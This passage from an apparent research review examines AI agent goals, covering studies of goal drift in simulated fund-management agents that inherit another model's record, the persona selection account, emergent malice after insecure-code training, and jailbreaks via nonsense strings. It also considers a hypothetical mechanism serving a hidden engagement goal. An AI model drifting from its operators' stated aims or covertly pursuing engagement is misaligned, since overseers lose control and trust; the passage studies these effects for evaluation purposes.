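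Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instruction and compares it with the text so far to work out what remains to be done, rather than maintaining a goal throughout the task. If so, anything else in the text that looks like a goal could affect the agent at every step.

### Aims picked up from earlier work

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong that influence can be. The agents in the study managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt instructed them to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to favour low-emission companies. The two aims required different stocks. The researchers measured goal drift on a scale from 0 to 1. For a fully invested fund, it is the share of money in the wrong stocks.

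Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted towards low emissions, while seven newer models or variants showed almost no drift. The newer ones then took over from GPT-4o-mini after step 30, with its full record in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift in the same direction, although both had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch. The variants of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the stock-trading experiments.

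Qwen's focus on emissions came from the record, though an evaluator who saw only the last ten steps might conclude that Qwen cares about emissions. Qwen contributed a readiness to continue what was in the record. That readiness may itself be a disposition, since it differs between models, but it would lead Qwen to pursue profit just as easily if the record showed earlier steps doing so. The four radio stations run by different models raised the same problem, because each model was reading its own past broadcasts.

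Some of the drift was inertia or confusion. In one experiment, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A system prompt that explicitly told them to use the whole budget, including stocks already held, fixed the problem for GPT-5 mini but made little difference to most others. Obedience to the system prompt also did not predict which models would drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, yet it was among the models most influenced by the record. Menon and colleagues used a single GPT-4o-mini record for the main takeover test. A smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggests that the effect depends a lot on the setting.

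For the charity, this means checking what an earlier agent left in the shared folder. If a model plans a publicity campaign after reading a month of notes about publicity, the evaluator should run it again with no notes, and again with notes about translating leaflets. If the campaign reflects a tendency of the model, it would appear in all three conditions rather than change with the notes, as an inherited aim would.

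### One account of where stable tendencies come from

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for why models have stable tendencies even though context can change their behavior this much. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which requires imitating the people and characters in it. Later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this account, a model's dispositions are mostly that character's traits, and training works by providing evidence about what kind of character it is.

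The account explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, even though that has nothing to do with code. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training changes the model's whole character. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would comply with such a request.

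Marks and colleagues also describe a case in which preferences appear outside the Assistant's own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user tossing a coin to choose between a harmless maths problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the coin result that led to the maths problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds in tests of this kind. The trained model's preference persisted even when it was writing the user's words, which is similar to persisting through a change of harness.

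If the account is right, a paraphrase that suggests the same kind of assistant should leave the plan's aims roughly unchanged, while a phrase that suggests a different character should change many of them together. Marks and colleagues don't test this on mandates. If the director writes "Let's smash our reach targets!", the model may write as a sales manager would, making the newsletter, the press story and the follower dashboard all more likely. If models instead respond to each phrase piecemeal, the likelihood of each subgoal should change independently. The evaluator would need to rule out the simpler explanation that the phrase made "reach" sound more like publicity, for example by putting the same tone into a mandate about the electricity bill and checking whether sales-like subgoals appear there too.

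Long or unusual contexts should also be able to move a model away from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis*, a study of several models' activations, supports this. It identifies a direction in the activations that tracks how strongly a model is operating as its default assistant, and finds that movement away from that default along this direction predicts uncharacteristic behaviour. Measuring this movement for each wording of a mandate might show which paraphrases change the model's character.

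The account's weakness is that it can be used to explain away too much. Nonsense strings can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and no character would plausibly be swayed by them. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to faults in how the network portrays the Assistant. That may be correct, but an evaluator could dismiss any inconvenient effect of wording in the same way. To test the account on plans, someone would have to say beforehand which rewordings imply a different character, ideally without having seen how the model responds to them.

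Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They describe an alternative in which training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve a goal of its own, such as keeping users engaged. Rewording the mandate might then produce a brisk marketer in one run and a gentle community worker in another. Their subgoals would differ, but both would keep the director coming back. A coder who compared only the subgoals would record high variation across wordings and miss the aim that both characters served.
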